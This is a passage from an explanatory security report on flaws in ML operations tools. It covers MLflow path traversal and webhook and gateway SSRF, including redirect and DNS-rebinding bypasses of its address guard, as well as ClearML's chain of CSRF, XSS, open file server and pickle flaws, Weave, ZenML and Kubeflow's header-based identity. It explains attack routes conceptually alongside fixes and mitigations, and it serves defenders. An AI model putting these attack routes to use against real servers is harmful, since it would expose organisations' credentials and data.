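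Less public information is available about two more recent flaws. Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers, published the first as ZDI-25-931. Its advisory, *MLflow Tracking Server Model Creation Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), credits the discovery to Mas Fadilullah dzaki. MLflow did not properly check a path that a user supplied when creating a model, so an outsider without a login could run code as the account that runs the server. The programme reported the flaw to MLflow on May 29, 2025, and published it on October 3 with a link to the fix. The advisory does not explain how a bad path led to running code, but overwriting a file is the most likely way. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-2033* (2026) reproduces an almost identical description of the second flaw, except that this flaw is in the code that handles artifact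 paths.

Forecasts of attacks also suggest that flaws allowing attackers to write files are more urgent than those that only allow reading. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. SonicWall quoted an estimate of 93% for CVE-2023-6018, which allows writing, while OpenCVE shows 2.7% for CVE-2024-1483, which only allows reading. The gap is very large, although the estimates come from different dates and neither is a record of actual attacks.

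### A sounder repair

A more reliable approach is for MLflow to work out exactly which file it is about to open, and only then decide whether to allow it. For a file on the server's disk, this takes four steps:

1. Decode the request once and attach the file name to the folder.
2. Work out the final path, following all dots and any links to other folders.
3. Compare that path with the permitted folder, and refuse the request if the file is outside it.
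4. Open the same path that passed the check, and never go back to the original text.

In the example with the team's plots, the program would determine the actual path it was about to open, "/team/plots#old", and reject it because it is not inside "/team/plots". It wouldn't need a rule about "#", because it would no longer depend on predicting how the disk will read the text. The same method deals with single dots, repeated decoding and drive letters. The comparison has to use whole folder names, because "/team/plots#old" begins with the same characters as "/team/plots" and would pass a check that compared only the opening characters.

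The permitted folder must also come from someone trustworthy. The attacker chose the folder in CVE-2023-1177 and the experiment's storage location in CVE-2024-1594. Checking that a file is inside a folder gives no protection if the attacker chose both. An administrator should therefore set an outer folder, and users should only be able to choose locations within it.

Finally, every function that opens, writes or deletes a file should run the same path check just before it does so. CVE-2023-1177 existed because MLflow protected one function for fetching files but not another. CVE-2026-2614 existed because MLflow checked the source when saving it, except for prompts, but not when using it. Checking the path just before opening the file would have caught both. It would also have caught the file names from malicious servers in CVE-2023-6018 and CVE-2024-0520, if the code for saving downloads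 had used the same check.

The Windows flaw affected seven functions at once because they shared a check, but sharing it also let the developers fix all seven by correcting one function. Separate checks would probably have contained more mistakes in total, and the developers would have had to find each one.

This method works less well for remote storage, because the tracking server can't use its own disk to check where an address on another machine leads, and different storage systems interpret paths differently. Limiting what the server's credentials can open is better protection there. When MLflow's developers fixed the remote-address flaw in 2023, their advisory, which OSV reproduces, strongly recommended restricting the server's cloud credentials to files related to MLflow. A traversal flaw would then expose models and datasets, but not the rest of the company's storage. Running the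 server under an account with few permissions similarly limits what an attacker could reach on its own disk.

The same advisory told administrators to limit who could reach the server. Of these measures, only this one also keeps outsiders from exploiting undiscovered flaws.

### How many servers outsiders could reach

In 2023, many teams had not limited access to their MLflow servers. *AIØD*, Protect AI's announcement of the first two CVEs, reported that a scan had found more than 800 publicly accessible MLflow users, including some Fortune 500 companies. The company later gave the exact number of servers at that time as 867. By late April the number had passed 1,000, which Protect AI described as a 25% increase in a couple of months. These counts cover servers reachable from the internet, whatever version they ran, so some may already have been patched. They leave out servers on company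 networks, which an intruder could attack after breaking in some other way.

More recent surveys cover AI software in general. The internet monitoring firm Censys detected more than 294,000 internet addresses associated with AI services in early 2026, up from 183,000 in October 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had a login barrier at the web level. The totals are so far apart that the surveys must have counted different things, and neither can be used as a count of MLflow servers. CrowdSec, which tracks attacks across its customers' networks, suggested in August 2026 that relatively few MLflow servers are exposed, but did not publish a number.

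## How MLflow was made to fetch cloud credentials

Three flaws from 2026 let people choose where MLflow sent a request, a type of flaw called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Two were in the registry's webhooks and one was in the gateway. The webhook flaws followed a similar course to the path traversal flaws, which let outsiders choose which file MLflow opened. At first MLflow did not check webhook addresses at all. Its developers then added a check, but it examined one address while the server connected to another.

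### Why a model registry sends requests

A webhook makes the registry send a message to another program when an event the user has chosen occurs, so that program doesn't have to keep checking the registry for changes.

Databricks announced webhooks for its hosted registry in 2022. *Streamline MLOps with MLflow Model Registry Webhooks* (Bilal, Zumar and colleagues, 2022) describes using them to start an automated software build when someone creates a new model version, and to alert a team on Slack when someone asks to move a model to production. Open source MLflow now has webhooks too, which MLflow's *Webhooks* describes as experimental. They can report new models and versions, changes to tags, aliases and prompts, and a team going over its gateway budget.

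The bank's fraud team, for example, could set MLflow to notify a testing system whenever anyone registers a new version of the payments model. The message would contain the model's name, version number and file location. MLflow can also sign the message with a shared secret so that the testing system can confirm where it came from, but the signature doesn't protect the MLflow server from a user who supplies a dangerous destination address.

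Teams use different tools, so MLflow can't ship with a fixed list of permitted addresses. It has to connect to addresses that users supply, which is what an SSRF attacker wants a server to do.

### No check on the address

In the first webhook flaw, CVE-2026-2393, MLflow sent messages to any address a user supplied. OSV's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in mlflow/mlflow* (2026) warns that an attacker could direct the server to internal services or the cloud metadata service, and might steal credentials that way.

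OffSeq's *CVE-2026-2393* lists the flaw's score as 7.1. The score partly reflects the scorers' assumption that the attacker had an account, which fits a server with logins turned on. On a server without them, anyone who could reach the webhook interface could presumably have exploited the flaw, so the score probably understates the danger there.

OSV lists 3.9.0 as the release that fixed the flaw, but SecurityWeek, summarising MLflow's advisory, reports that the fix came in 3.10.0. If the advisory is right, a team that relied on OSV and upgraded to 3.9.0 was still unprotected. The CVE entry came late, on May 11, the same day as the entry for the prompt-tag flaw.

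### The guard and its gap

Web addresses usually contain a name, such as "example.com". Before connecting, a program must look the name up in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numeric IP address. Some ranges of IP addresses are reserved for internal use, including private network addresses, the "loopback" addresses a machine uses to contact itself, and the "link-local" range that contains the metadata service.

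MLflow's new guard looked up the IP address for the name in a webhook's URL and rejected the webhook if that address was in one of these ranges. It also required HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. MLflow ran the check when a user created or edited a webhook and again whenever it sent a message, so the check also covered webhooks created before the guard was added. MLflow's documentation described this as protection against using webhooks to probe internal services and metadata addresses.

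CVE-2026-64849 let attackers get past the guard because MLflow checked only the address the user supplied. A website can answer a request with a redirect, a reply containing a different address to try, and MLflow followed redirects without checking the new address. An attacker could set up a webhook for a public website they controlled, which passed the check, and have that website redirect MLflow to an internal address. The HTTPS rule didn't apply to the redirect either, so it could lead to a metadata service that uses unencrypted HTTP.

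An attacker could also get past the check using DNS rebinding. MLflow looked up the website's domain name for the check, then looked it up again to make the connection. NVD's *CVE-2026-64849 Detail* (2026) describes this as failing to pin the validated address. Whoever owns a domain name controls the answers to these lookups, so an attacker could give a harmless public IP address the first time and an internal one the second time.

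On its own, rebinding was probably harder to use than a redirect. The webhook's address had to use HTTPS, so the internal service would have needed a valid certificate for the attacker's domain name, which it was very unlikely to have. A redirect to an unencrypted address avoided this problem.

Both routes have the same cause as the "#" flaws in MLflow's file paths. The guard's check of the first address was correct, but the server then connected somewhere else.

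The flaw affected only versions from 3.3.0 up to but not including 3.15.0, according to Rapid7 (2026), although SecurityWeek quotes a warning that all versions before 3.15.0 were vulnerable. The earliest versions in Rapid7's range predate the guard, so an attacker targeting a server that ran one of them would not have needed a redirect.

### Why the test function made the flaw worse

When MLflow sends a webhook message, the reply normally stays on the server, which only has to determine whether the message arrived and whether to retry. An attacker who relied on normal delivery could therefore make the server contact an internal service but couldn't read the reply, which would contain the stolen credentials.

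MLflow also has a function for testing webhooks, which sends a sample message. The function returned the status code and full text of whatever reply the server received. That text may explain why the bank's testing system rejected a message. But if a redirect had led to the metadata service, the text could contain temporary credentials for the server's cloud role. Security researchers call an SSRF that exposes the full reply "full-read".

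An older flaw shows how much the reply matters. OSV's *MLFlow SSRF via gateway_proxy_handler* (2025) describes an SSRF flaw in MLflow's gateway that was fixed in version 3.1.0. Its CVSS score is 5.8, against 9.3 for the webhook flaw, CVE-2026-64849. The ratings behind the two scores differ only on confidentiality. The gateway flaw's scorers assumed that attackers would learn nothing, while the webhook flaw's scorers assumed a serious loss of secrets.

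If the test function had returned only a status code, outsiders could still have used it to find out which internal services existed, but not to read credentials.

CraftedSignal's *MLflow Tracking Server Unauthenticated Full-Read SSRF via Webhook Delivery* (2026) points out that some redirects preserve the original type of request, which can carry instructions. Besides reading replies, an attacker might use such a redirect to operate an internal management tool, such as the service that controls containers on a machine, and might eventually run code that way.

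### The attacks of August 2026

GitHub, which assigns CVE numbers for many open source projects, reserved one for this flaw on July 20, according to the CVE Program's record. The flaw became public on August 2, according to Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026). The CVE entry followed on August 17, so attackers had 15 days to read about the flaw before any CVE alert went out.

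The security company watchTowr runs a network of honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks. It reported that attackers were scanning the internet for MLflow servers and trying to exploit the flaw within hours of the CVE assignment. Attackers may have tried earlier, since watchTowr's public statements don't cover the two weeks before the assignment.

On August 19, CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security alerted Canadian organisations the same day in its *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026). CISA gave US federal agencies until September 2 to install the update, according to SecurityWeek.

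CraftedSignal's entry for the flaw, last updated on August 19, gave an Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimate of only a 0.35% chance of attacks within 30 days. By then, watchTowr had already recorded attacks. A team that ranked its work by that estimate would have put the update near the bottom of its list.

#### Attempts and confirmed thefts

It is well established that attackers tried to steal credentials. It is much less clear how often they succeeded.

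News outlets, including SecurityWeek, relied mainly on watchTowr when they reported that attackers were stealing credentials, but watchTowr's own wording varied. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, quotes a LinkedIn post in which the company first said that attackers were "exfiltrating cloud credentials and secrets", then described its honeypots as "capturing attempts against cloud-hosted instances". Yordan Ganchev, a threat intelligence specialist at watchTowr, was more careful, telling Cyber Daily that the honeypot data showed attackers targeting MLflow systems "in an attempt to extract credentials and secrets".

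The evidence better supports the more careful version. A honeypot can show which address an attacker tried to reach and what they hoped to find there, but not whether the same request worked on a real company's server, which might have had a login, a firewall or a better protected metadata service.

The flaw is in CISA's KEV catalog, and CISA (2026) bases such listings on "evidence of active exploitation". Its assessment in the CVE record also says that the flaw is being actively exploited and that the attack can be automated. Neither the listing nor the assessment identifies a victim or confirms that anyone obtained working credentials.

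Some thefts probably succeeded, because attackers were scanning indiscriminately and the attack was easy to repeat, but the number of victims is unknown. Robbie Mueller, an engineer at the security company ArmorCode, told Cyber Daily that affected organisations can be hard to count if they don't keep accurate records of which MLflow servers they run and which are reachable from the internet. The harm to each victim would depend on what the server's cloud role was allowed to do.

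### The gateway that never used the guard

CVE-2026-71211 is an SSRF flaw in a different part of MLflow, the gateway that passes requests to outside model providers. To set up a connection, a user stores a provider's key in MLflow as a "gateway secret" and can include the web address where the gateway should send requests. A team might change that address to use a model on its own machines.

According to NVD, MLflow stored this address without checking it. When someone later used the connection, the gateway sent a request there and returned the full reply. The existing webhook guard could have rejected internal addresses, but the gateway code never called it. An attacker could therefore enter an internal address directly, as in CVE-2026-2393, and read the reply without needing a redirect or a DNS change.

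With logins turned on, MLflow lets only administrators create or test a webhook, but anyone with an account could create a gateway secret, because the developers had left that action out of the list that matches actions to permissions. Someone with a read-only account, such as an auditor or a contractor at the bank, could have used the gateway to request the server's cloud credentials.

A related flaw in the same feature, CVE-2026-4035, let a user send the server's environment variables (settings that often include passwords and cloud keys) to an address of their choice. The user entered a variable's name where the provider's key should go, and MLflow replaced the name with the real value before sending it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4035* gives this flaw a score of 9.1 and lists 3.11.0 as the fixed version. That fix did not affect CVE-2026-71211 because it dealt with the key and left the address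 unchecked.

It is unclear whether MLflow has fixed CVE-2026-71211. NVD received the entry on August 5, three days after the webhook flaw became public, and in late August the entry still listed no fixed version. The published descriptions of the 3.15.0 fix cover webhooks and don't mention the gateway. A later release, such as 3.18.0 in November, may contain a fix. Until MLflow confirms one, administrators should not rely on upgrading alone and should also restrict what the server can reach.

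Adding the webhook guard to the gateway would be a quick fix, but it might not suit every team. The guard rejects all private addresses, so it would stop a bank's gateway from reaching a language model on the bank's own network. A list of approved destinations that only an administrator could change would allow that connection without opening the rest of the network.

### Repairs inside MLflow

Checking every redirect would have stopped the easiest attack using CVE-2026-64849. MLflow would have to look up each new address, apply the same rules as it did to the original, and abandon the request if the address failed. It could also refuse redirects entirely, which would be simpler and would inconvenience users little, since the person who sets up a webhook can usually supply the final address. Neither change would have helped with CVE-2026-2393 or CVE-2026-71211, which let users enter an internal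 address directly.

To prevent DNS rebinding, MLflow should look up a website's name once, check the resulting IP address and connect to that same address, using the name only to verify the website's certificate. It should do the same after each redirect. Otherwise, an attacker could redirect MLflow to another name that leads to a public address during the check and an internal one during the connection.

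These repairs protect only the code that uses them, as the gateway flaw shows. Sending every request to a user-supplied address through one shared function would reduce the risk of leaving some code unprotected, as with file paths.

### Repairs around the server

Administrators can also restrict the server's outbound traffic with a firewall. OpenCVE (2026) recommends blocking connections from the MLflow server to internal networks and metadata addresses. Such a rule applies whichever part of MLflow sends the request, so it would have stopped attackers from using any of the three flaws to reach the blocked addresses. It would also limit undiscovered SSRF flaws.

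But the server has legitimate uses for some of those addresses. It may need an internal database, and if it gets its storage credentials from a cloud role, it needs the metadata service too. If the bank blocked that service completely, MLflow might be unable to save models. The bank could instead give the server its storage credentials another way, or send webhook and gateway traffic through a separate proxy that blocks internal destinations.

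Requiring session tokens for the metadata service avoids much of this difficulty. In the older version of Amazon's service, a program can get credentials with a simple web request. The newer version requires it to get a token first, using a different type of request, and attach that token when it asks for credentials. Amazon's current storage libraries do this automatically, so MLflow can still reach its bucket. An attacker who controls only the destination of a webhook can't choose the type of request or attach a token, so neither webhook flaw would have given an attacker credentials.

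It is less clear whether tokens would have stopped CVE-2026-71211, because that depends on how much control the gateway gives users over the requests it forwards, and NVD specifies only that users can choose the address and path. Google's and Microsoft's metadata services offer similar protection against simple SSRF by requiring a special header with each request.

Tokens are useful only if administrators make them compulsory, because an attacker can use the older kind of request on any machine that still answers it. CraftedSignal recommends isolating MLflow servers from the older version of the metadata service. Even compulsory tokens protect only the metadata service, so an attacker could still use SSRF to reach an internal database or management tool.

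OpenCVE suggests that teams that can't upgrade immediately block the webhook test function or limit it to logged-in users. Blocking the function would stop attackers from using it to read replies, but webhooks could still send requests to internal addresses. Requiring logins would have kept anonymous outsiders away from the webhooks, and Rapid7 notes that CVE-2026-64849 does not itself bypass logins.

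Upgrading to version 3.15.0 fixes CVE-2026-64849 but doesn't cancel credentials an attacker has already taken. watchTowr, quoted by SecurityWeek, therefore advised installing the update, searching the server's logs for signs of an intrusion and checking whether any credentials had been exposed.

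## Flaws in ClearML, Weights & Biases and other trackers

HiddenLayer published six flaws in ClearML four months before its report on MLflow's pickle loaders. Most were limited on their own. For example, one required access to the victim's project, and another required an ID that a stranger couldn't look up. HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Operations* (2024) shows how an attacker could combine them to run code on the computers of people who had never had contact with the attacker.

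### The six flaws

HiddenLayer found at least one flaw in each part of a ClearML installation. Data scientists use a client library on their own machines and a web interface in their browsers. Both send requests to an API server, which creates and changes projects. By default, a separate file server stores artifacts and models, and a MongoDB database stores users' details.

Two of the flaws were in the client library. CVE-2024-24590 is a pickle flaw like the ones HiddenLayer later reported in MLflow. The victim triggers it by fetching a malicious artifact with the library's "get" function. CVE-2024-24591 is a path traversal flaw in the code for datasets, which can include links to files stored elsewhere. The library saved each linked file wherever the dataset specified, so an attacker could write files anywhere the victim's account allowed. A link could also point to a file already on the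 victim's machine, and HiddenLayer warned that the library might copy a private file into a folder that outsiders can read. To exploit either flaw, an attacker first needed another way to get a malicious artifact or dataset into a project the victim used, then had to wait for the victim to open it.

CVE-2024-24592 was in ClearML's file server, which required no login. Anyone who could reach it could upload, download, change or delete files, including other users' files. If an attacker replaced a model this way, the web interface still showed the original file size and checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents), so a data scientist looking at the entry would see nothing wrong. But the attacker had to know where the model was. ClearML put each file in a folder whose name included the ID of a task (ClearML's term for a run), and attackers could see task IDs only in their own workspace.

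ClearML's API server had a cross-site request forgery (CSRF) flaw, CVE-2024-24593. When someone logs in to a website, their browser stores a cookie that identifies them and attaches it to later requests to that site. Unless the site or browser prevents it, this includes requests triggered by a page on a different site. ClearML's server had no protection against this, so a malicious page could make a logged-in visitor's browser send commands to ClearML in the visitor's name. The attacker had to persuade someone to visit the page. The page normally couldn't read the replies, so the attack was better suited to changing settings than to stealing files.

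CVE-2024-24594 was an XSS flaw in ClearML's web interface. Users can attach sample images to a task by uploading them or giving a web address. If the address ended in ".html", ClearML displayed the page as trusted content, and any script on it ran in the browser of whoever opened the samples tab. The attacker needed access to a project whose samples other people would look at.

The last flaw, CVE-2024-24595, affected only the open source version. Its database stored passwords as plain text and had no access control. Since the database isn't reachable from outside by default, an attacker would have had to break into the server first. The passwords could still be valuable, because people reuse them on other sites.

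### How an attacker could combine them

Suppose the bank's fraud team runs ClearML on a server reachable from the internet, and an attacker has no access to the team's workspace. The attacker publishes a blog post of ClearML tips (HiddenLayer's example) and hides a forged request in the page. When a team member reads the post while logged in to ClearML, the member's browser sends ClearML a request to invite the attacker's account to the workspace. ClearML accepts the request because it includes the member's cookie.

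The attacker can now see the team's projects and task IDs, which give the locations of the team's files on the file server. Because the file server is open to anyone, the attacker can replace a model the team has already checked or add a new artifact to a project. When a colleague loads the file, the attacker's code runs on the colleague's machine and can reach the same data and cloud storage as the colleague. This works even if the colleague never saw the blog post and their machine is behind a firewall that would have blocked a direct attack.

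The attacker could use the XSS flaw to spread the attack by adding a sample with a script that repeats the forged invitation. Each person who views the sample may give the attacker access to another workspace. Only the first victim has to visit an outside page, because the others encounter the script in a project they trust. HiddenLayer thought this could eventually compromise every user of a server.

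HiddenLayer tested the pickle step with a file that only reported who had loaded it, on which device and when. The first attempt failed because the client library's upload function recorded the file's location in a second, harmless pickle, which the victim's library would load first. The researchers then wrote a script that bypassed the upload function and sent their own pickle to the API in place of the harmless one, and the server accepted it.

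An attacker wouldn't have needed the forged request on some servers. HiddenLayer searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and got 179 results for ClearML. It found that 19% of the reachable servers had no login for the web interface, and some of the others let anyone register an account. ClearML's documentation warned at the time that administrators had to take extra steps to secure a server.

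According to GCVE (2024), HiddenLayer scored the pickle flaw 8.0, assuming the attacker needs an account, while NVD scored it 8.8, assuming the attacker doesn't. The same record shows that in February 2024 CISA noted a working demonstration but no attacks.

### Which fixes exist

HiddenLayer thanked ClearML for working to resolve the flaws "well within the 90-day window" that researchers commonly allow. ClearML fixed the client library quickly, but its release notes and documentation show a more mixed record of fixing the server.

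| Flaw | Component | Fix or relevant setting |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-24590 (pickle) | Client library | Hash check in client 1.14.3 |
| CVE-2024-24591 (path traversal) | Client library | Fixed in client 1.14.2 |
| CVE-2024-24592 (no login) | File server | Token check in server 1.16.0 |
| CVE-2024-24593 (CSRF) | API server | Safer cookie default in server 1.14.1 |
| CVE-2024-24594 (XSS) | Web interface | Optional setting that blocks users' scripts |
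| CVE-2024-24595 (plain-text passwords) | Database | Optional hashed passwords |

Advisory databases disagree about several of these. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2024-24590* (2024) still listed no solution for the pickle flaw. But ClearML's *Version 1.14*, the release notes for that series, states that the hash check in 1.14.3 resolves this CVE. The official GCVE record agrees, as does Safety, a service that tracks flaws in Python packages. GitLab's outdated entry also gives 1.14.1 as the last affected version, so a team that relied on it might think 1.14.2 was safe.

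#### The file server

CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2024-24592* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, still listed every version of the file server as affected in June 2026, which is also wrong. ClearML documents that the file server has used token authentication since version 1.16.0, and that earlier versions were open even if the administrator had set up logins for the web interface. Tenable's *ClearML < 1.16.0 Unauthenticated File Access* (2025), a check for the security company's scanner, also gives 1.16.0 as the first safe version.

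ClearML added authentication to its file server in version 1.16.0, well after the other fixes. On July 1, almost five months after HiddenLayer's publication, GitHub user mathematicalmichael (2024) reported in *after upgrading to 1.16.0, images dont load in web UI* that some plots no longer appeared. The browser was requesting them from the file server without the login cookie. A ClearML maintainer suggested turning off the authentication to see whether that helped. The user refused because they had wanted the authentication, and later switched to an encrypted tunnel to reach the server. ClearML now recommends routing the requests through a proxy, which keeps both the plots and the authentication working.

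Other teams may have taken the easier option of turning authentication off. Tenable's scanner wouldn't detect this on a server running 1.16.0, because it checks only the version number that the server reports. ClearML also warns administrators to change the server's default secrets, since anyone can look them up.

#### Forged requests

The CSRF fix is harder to confirm. MITRE's *CVE-2024-24593* (2024) lists server versions before 1.14.2 as affected, but ClearML's notes for the 1.14 series list no server release after 1.14.1 and don't mention the CVE. They do mention that 1.14.1 changed the default for the SameSite cookie setting to "Lax". With that setting, browsers leave the cookie out of most requests that other websites trigger, including those from POST forms, but still send it when a user follows an ordinary link.

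The change was probably meant as the fix, and it would stop many forged requests, but some could still get through if ClearML's API accepts commands through ordinary links. It also can't stop a script running in ClearML's own pages, because the browser treats that script's requests as coming from the same site, so an XSS flaw could still let an attacker act in a user's name.

#### Scripts and passwords

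*Clearml*, from the vulnerability data aggregator vuln.today, reports that the XSS flaw has no patch. Administrators can block all user-supplied scripts, but ClearML's web interface then stops displaying debug samples, a considerable loss for teams that work with images. Otherwise, each user decides whether to block scripts. It is unclear whether a later server release also corrected how ClearML decides which pages to trust.

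Administrators can also give ClearML hashed passwords, which are hard to reverse, but the basic example in its configuration guide uses plain text.

The databases differ on which software has the password flaw. Snyk withdrew its advisory for the client library, *Insufficiently Protected Credentials* (2024), because only the server is affected. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1257* (July 2026) still lists the client library as affected. A scanner that uses OSV's data could flag a data scientist's laptop, but upgrading the library there would not protect the passwords on the server.

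### What the hash check proves

Since version 1.14.3, ClearML's client library has compared the hash of a downloaded pickle with the hash recorded for that artifact. A match shows that the file is the one the record describes, but not that the file is harmless or that the person who created the record was honest.

The check works well against an attacker who can reach only the file server. In HiddenLayer's test, the web interface still displayed the old checksum after someone replaced a file, which suggests that ClearML stores the checksum separately from the file. The attacker could replace the fraud model but not its recorded hash. The client library would calculate a different hash for the replacement and could reject it before running any code. This protects users even if the file server is still open.

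The hash check doesn't stop an attacker who can also change the recorded hash. Someone who has joined the workspace through a forged invitation can upload a malicious pickle along with its correct hash. The hashes match, so the library loads the file. An attacker with permission to change existing artifacts could also replace a trusted model and update its hash. HiddenLayer's researchers created their own task through the API, so they would presumably have needed only to add the hash to pass the new check.

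The pseudonymous researcher xiaoyaoes made the same objection in *ClearML Pickle RCE PoC*, a report to huntr. Nobody appears to have confirmed the report, but the objection follows from what a hash is. A digital signature would be stronger if its secret key were kept outside the workspace, because an attacker would need that key to produce a valid signature. Users would still have to trust whoever signed the file.

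In JFrog's terms, version 1.14.3 fixed an implementation vulnerability, the failure to detect a swapped file, but not the inherent vulnerability of pickle. The fix also missed pickled DataFrames, a common format for tables of data. The library did not verify their hashes until version 2.1.6, according to ClearML's *Version 2.1*.

Version 2.1.7 added an option to refuse pickled artifacts. This addresses the inherent danger, but users have to turn it on, as with MLflow's switches.

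### Later ClearML flaws

Researchers have since found more flaws in how ClearML displays uploaded pages and unpacks downloaded files. Cisco Talos' *ClearML dataset upload XSS vulnerability* (2025) describes CVE-2024-39272, which affected the paid Enterprise server. Someone with an account could upload an HTML file in a dataset, and its scripts ran when another user viewed the file in a browser. HiddenLayer had found a similar flaw in debug samples, which are uploaded through a different feature. ClearML received the report on November 25, 2024 and released a patch on December 20.

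Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, gave this flaw a score of 9.0, whereas vuln.today lists 5.4 for the earlier one. The score may be high partly because the browser's local storage can contain keys for services such as Amazon S3, which a script could steal. Talos recommended making browsers download uploaded HTML files instead of displaying them, and also suggested restricting where scripts may come from. It considered removing scripts from the files optional, because this would alter data that a team might need for training.

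The same researcher, Edwin Molenaar of Cisco Meraki, found that users could still read disabled vaults. Cisco Talos warned that this flaw, CVE-2024-43779, might leak credentials, and reported that ClearML had patched both flaws. An administrator who had disabled a vault to retire its credentials would also have needed to revoke them.

The other recent flaws involve archives. ClearML's client library had a function for unpacking them safely, but it mishandled links, entries that point to another file or folder. An archive can contain a link that leads out of the destination folder, followed by a file to save through it. The file's name looks harmless, so a check that examines only names would allow it. This flaw, CVE-2025-8917, could let an attacker overwrite important files and run code. GCVE (2025) lists 2.0.2 as the fixed version.

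ClearML also unpacked zip files without checking the file names inside, as NVD's *CVE-2026-8387 Detail* (2026) explains. An attacker could use a dataset, artifact, model or saved offline session to write files elsewhere on the victim's machine. NVD lists several ways this could lead to code execution, such as overwriting an SSH key. Yet OSV's *CVE-2026-8387* scores the flaw at only 2.4. The scorers assumed that the attacker already had high privileges and could make only minor changes to data, which is hard to reconcile with the description.

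ClearML 2.1.8 is a safer minimum version than 2.1.6, which the CVE entry gives as the fix for the zip flaw. NVD lists versions up to 1.16.5 as affected but doesn't give the status of those between 1.16.5 and 2.1.6. It also names offline sessions as one route for an attack, yet ClearML's release notes list the zip check for those sessions under 2.1.7. Version 2.1.8 added a further path check for merging datasets.

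### Weave and ZenML

In July 2024, JFrog disclosed CVE-2024-7340, a path traversal flaw in Weave, W&B's toolkit for recording and evaluating what AI applications do. Weave's server let users fetch files from one folder but did not check that the requested path stayed inside it. JFrog's *W&B Weave server remote arbitrary file leak* (2024) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8.

In JFrog's example, the attacker is logged in with an ordinary account. The server keeps its database on a disk that Weave can read, and one of the database's files contains users' API keys, which let a script act as a particular user without a password. The attacker downloads the file, finds an administrator's key and uses it to send requests as the administrator. Weave's file-reading code doesn't grant the attacker new permissions itself, so the flaw raises the attacker's privileges only because the file contains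 a working key.

An intruder who can read files on an MLflow server may find no useful credentials, but a tracker that issues its own API keys has to store something to check them against. If it stores the keys themselves, one stolen file may let an intruder take over every account. Storing only hashes of the keys would make the file much less useful, and the same applies to ClearML's passwords.

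The flaw affected Weave versions up to 0.50.7. JFrog offered no workaround for teams that couldn't upgrade, but GitLab's *CVE-2024-7340* (2024) links to the change that fixed it. CISA recorded no attacks in its assessment in GCVE (2024). Teams that ran an affected server should still consider replacing their API keys after upgrading.

JFrog's researchers also found a flaw in the managed version of ZenML, a framework for building machine learning pipelines. A user with view-only access could gain full administrator rights and then read or change the credentials in ZenML's secret store. The result was much the same as in Weave, but the attacker didn't need to steal anyone's key because ZenML failed to enforce permissions. The flaw did not receive a CVE number.

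## Pipeline servers that run submitted code, such as Kubeflow

An intruder usually needs a flaw to run code on a tracking server, but a pipeline server is designed to run other people's code. A user describes a job by listing the programs to run, their order and the data they need, and the server runs them on its own machines. The bank's fraud team might submit a job that collects new payments every night, retrains the model on them and registers the result if it beats the current version. The job needs access to the payments data, the model bucket and the registry.

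A pipeline server cannot reliably distinguish a training program from one that copies payments data to an outsider. Anyone allowed to submit a job can therefore run any code, with whatever access the server gives to jobs. The login has to keep out people who shouldn't be able to do this, and isolation has to limit what authorized users' jobs can reach.

JFrog points out that the same applies to people who upload models to a serving system, because many model formats run code when loaded. Administrators may overlook this group, since uploading a new model almost always requires fewer privileges than editing an existing one.

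### Servers that took jobs from anyone on the network

In August 2024, JFrog reported that MLRun, Metaflow and Seldon Core, in their default configurations, let anyone who could reach them over the network run code. The platforms left authentication to the installer, who had to either keep the platform on a completely trusted network or add something like a reverse proxy.

Ray's maintainers defended the same arrangement when they disputed its CVE, and their argument has some merit. A company may already have a login system and not want a second one. If everyone on a research network is already allowed to run code on the cluster, a login adds little protection.

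Keeping everyone else off that network is difficult. If the bank installed one of these platforms on its office network, an intruder who took over a receptionist's laptop could submit a job that reads the payments data. According to JFrog, many people deploy a platform on their local network and expect it to have built-in access control.

JFrog's finding applies to 2024 versions, and later releases may have safer defaults. A team can check its installation by submitting a harmless job without logging in. JFrog also recommends turning off pipelines and model serving if nobody uses them.

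### How Kubeflow identifies its users

Kubeflow comes with a login, but separate components provide it. Google created Kubeflow in 2017, and it now belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also hosts Kubernetes. Users start at a central dashboard, where they can open Pipelines, which runs jobs, and Notebooks, which starts Jupyter and similar tools on the cluster. Other parts include a model registry and Katib, which tries many training settings to find the best ones.

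Each user or team has a profile with its own namespace, a section of the Kubernetes cluster with separate programs and permissions. Notebooks and jobs in a namespace run under a service account, an identity for programs instead of people. The separation is only partial. *Breaking Multi Tenancy*, a white paper from the German security company ERNW, explains that all profiles share one cluster and one gateway, the entry point for web traffic. Istio, a tool that controls traffic between programs, runs the gateway.

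When a member of the fraud team opens the dashboard, several components work together to identify them:

1. The request arrives at the gateway, and a component called oauth2-proxy looks for a valid login cookie.
2. If there isn't one, the user logs in through Dex, which can check their identity against the company's existing accounts.
3. The gateway passes the request on with the user's email address in a header, a labelled line of text that accompanies a web request.
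4. Istio's rules for the namespace check that the request came from an approved component, such as the gateway, and that the address in the header belongs to a member.

Pipelines then makes its own check of whether that user may perform the requested action, such as deleting a job.

### When the identity layer is missing

The services behind the gateway depend heavily on that header. *Kubeflow Security Audit* (Korczynski and Korczynski, 2025), a CNCF-funded review of six Kubeflow projects by the security company Ada Logics, found that the authentication functions in Katib and the Notebooks backend only checked whether the header was present. Katib also asked Kubernetes whether the named user had permission for the action, but it never confirmed that the request came from that user. Anyone who could send requests directly to these services could therefore impersonate an administrator by putting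 the administrator's address in the header.

The auditors provisionally rated this critical, warning that the rating could change significantly because they found the flaw late and ran out of time to investigate. The services can rely on the name they receive as long as every request has to pass through the gateway and the gateway replaces any identity header the user has written. But if an installer opens another route to the services, they have no defence of their own against a forged header. The auditors recommended that the services verify something secret, such as a token, before trusting the name.

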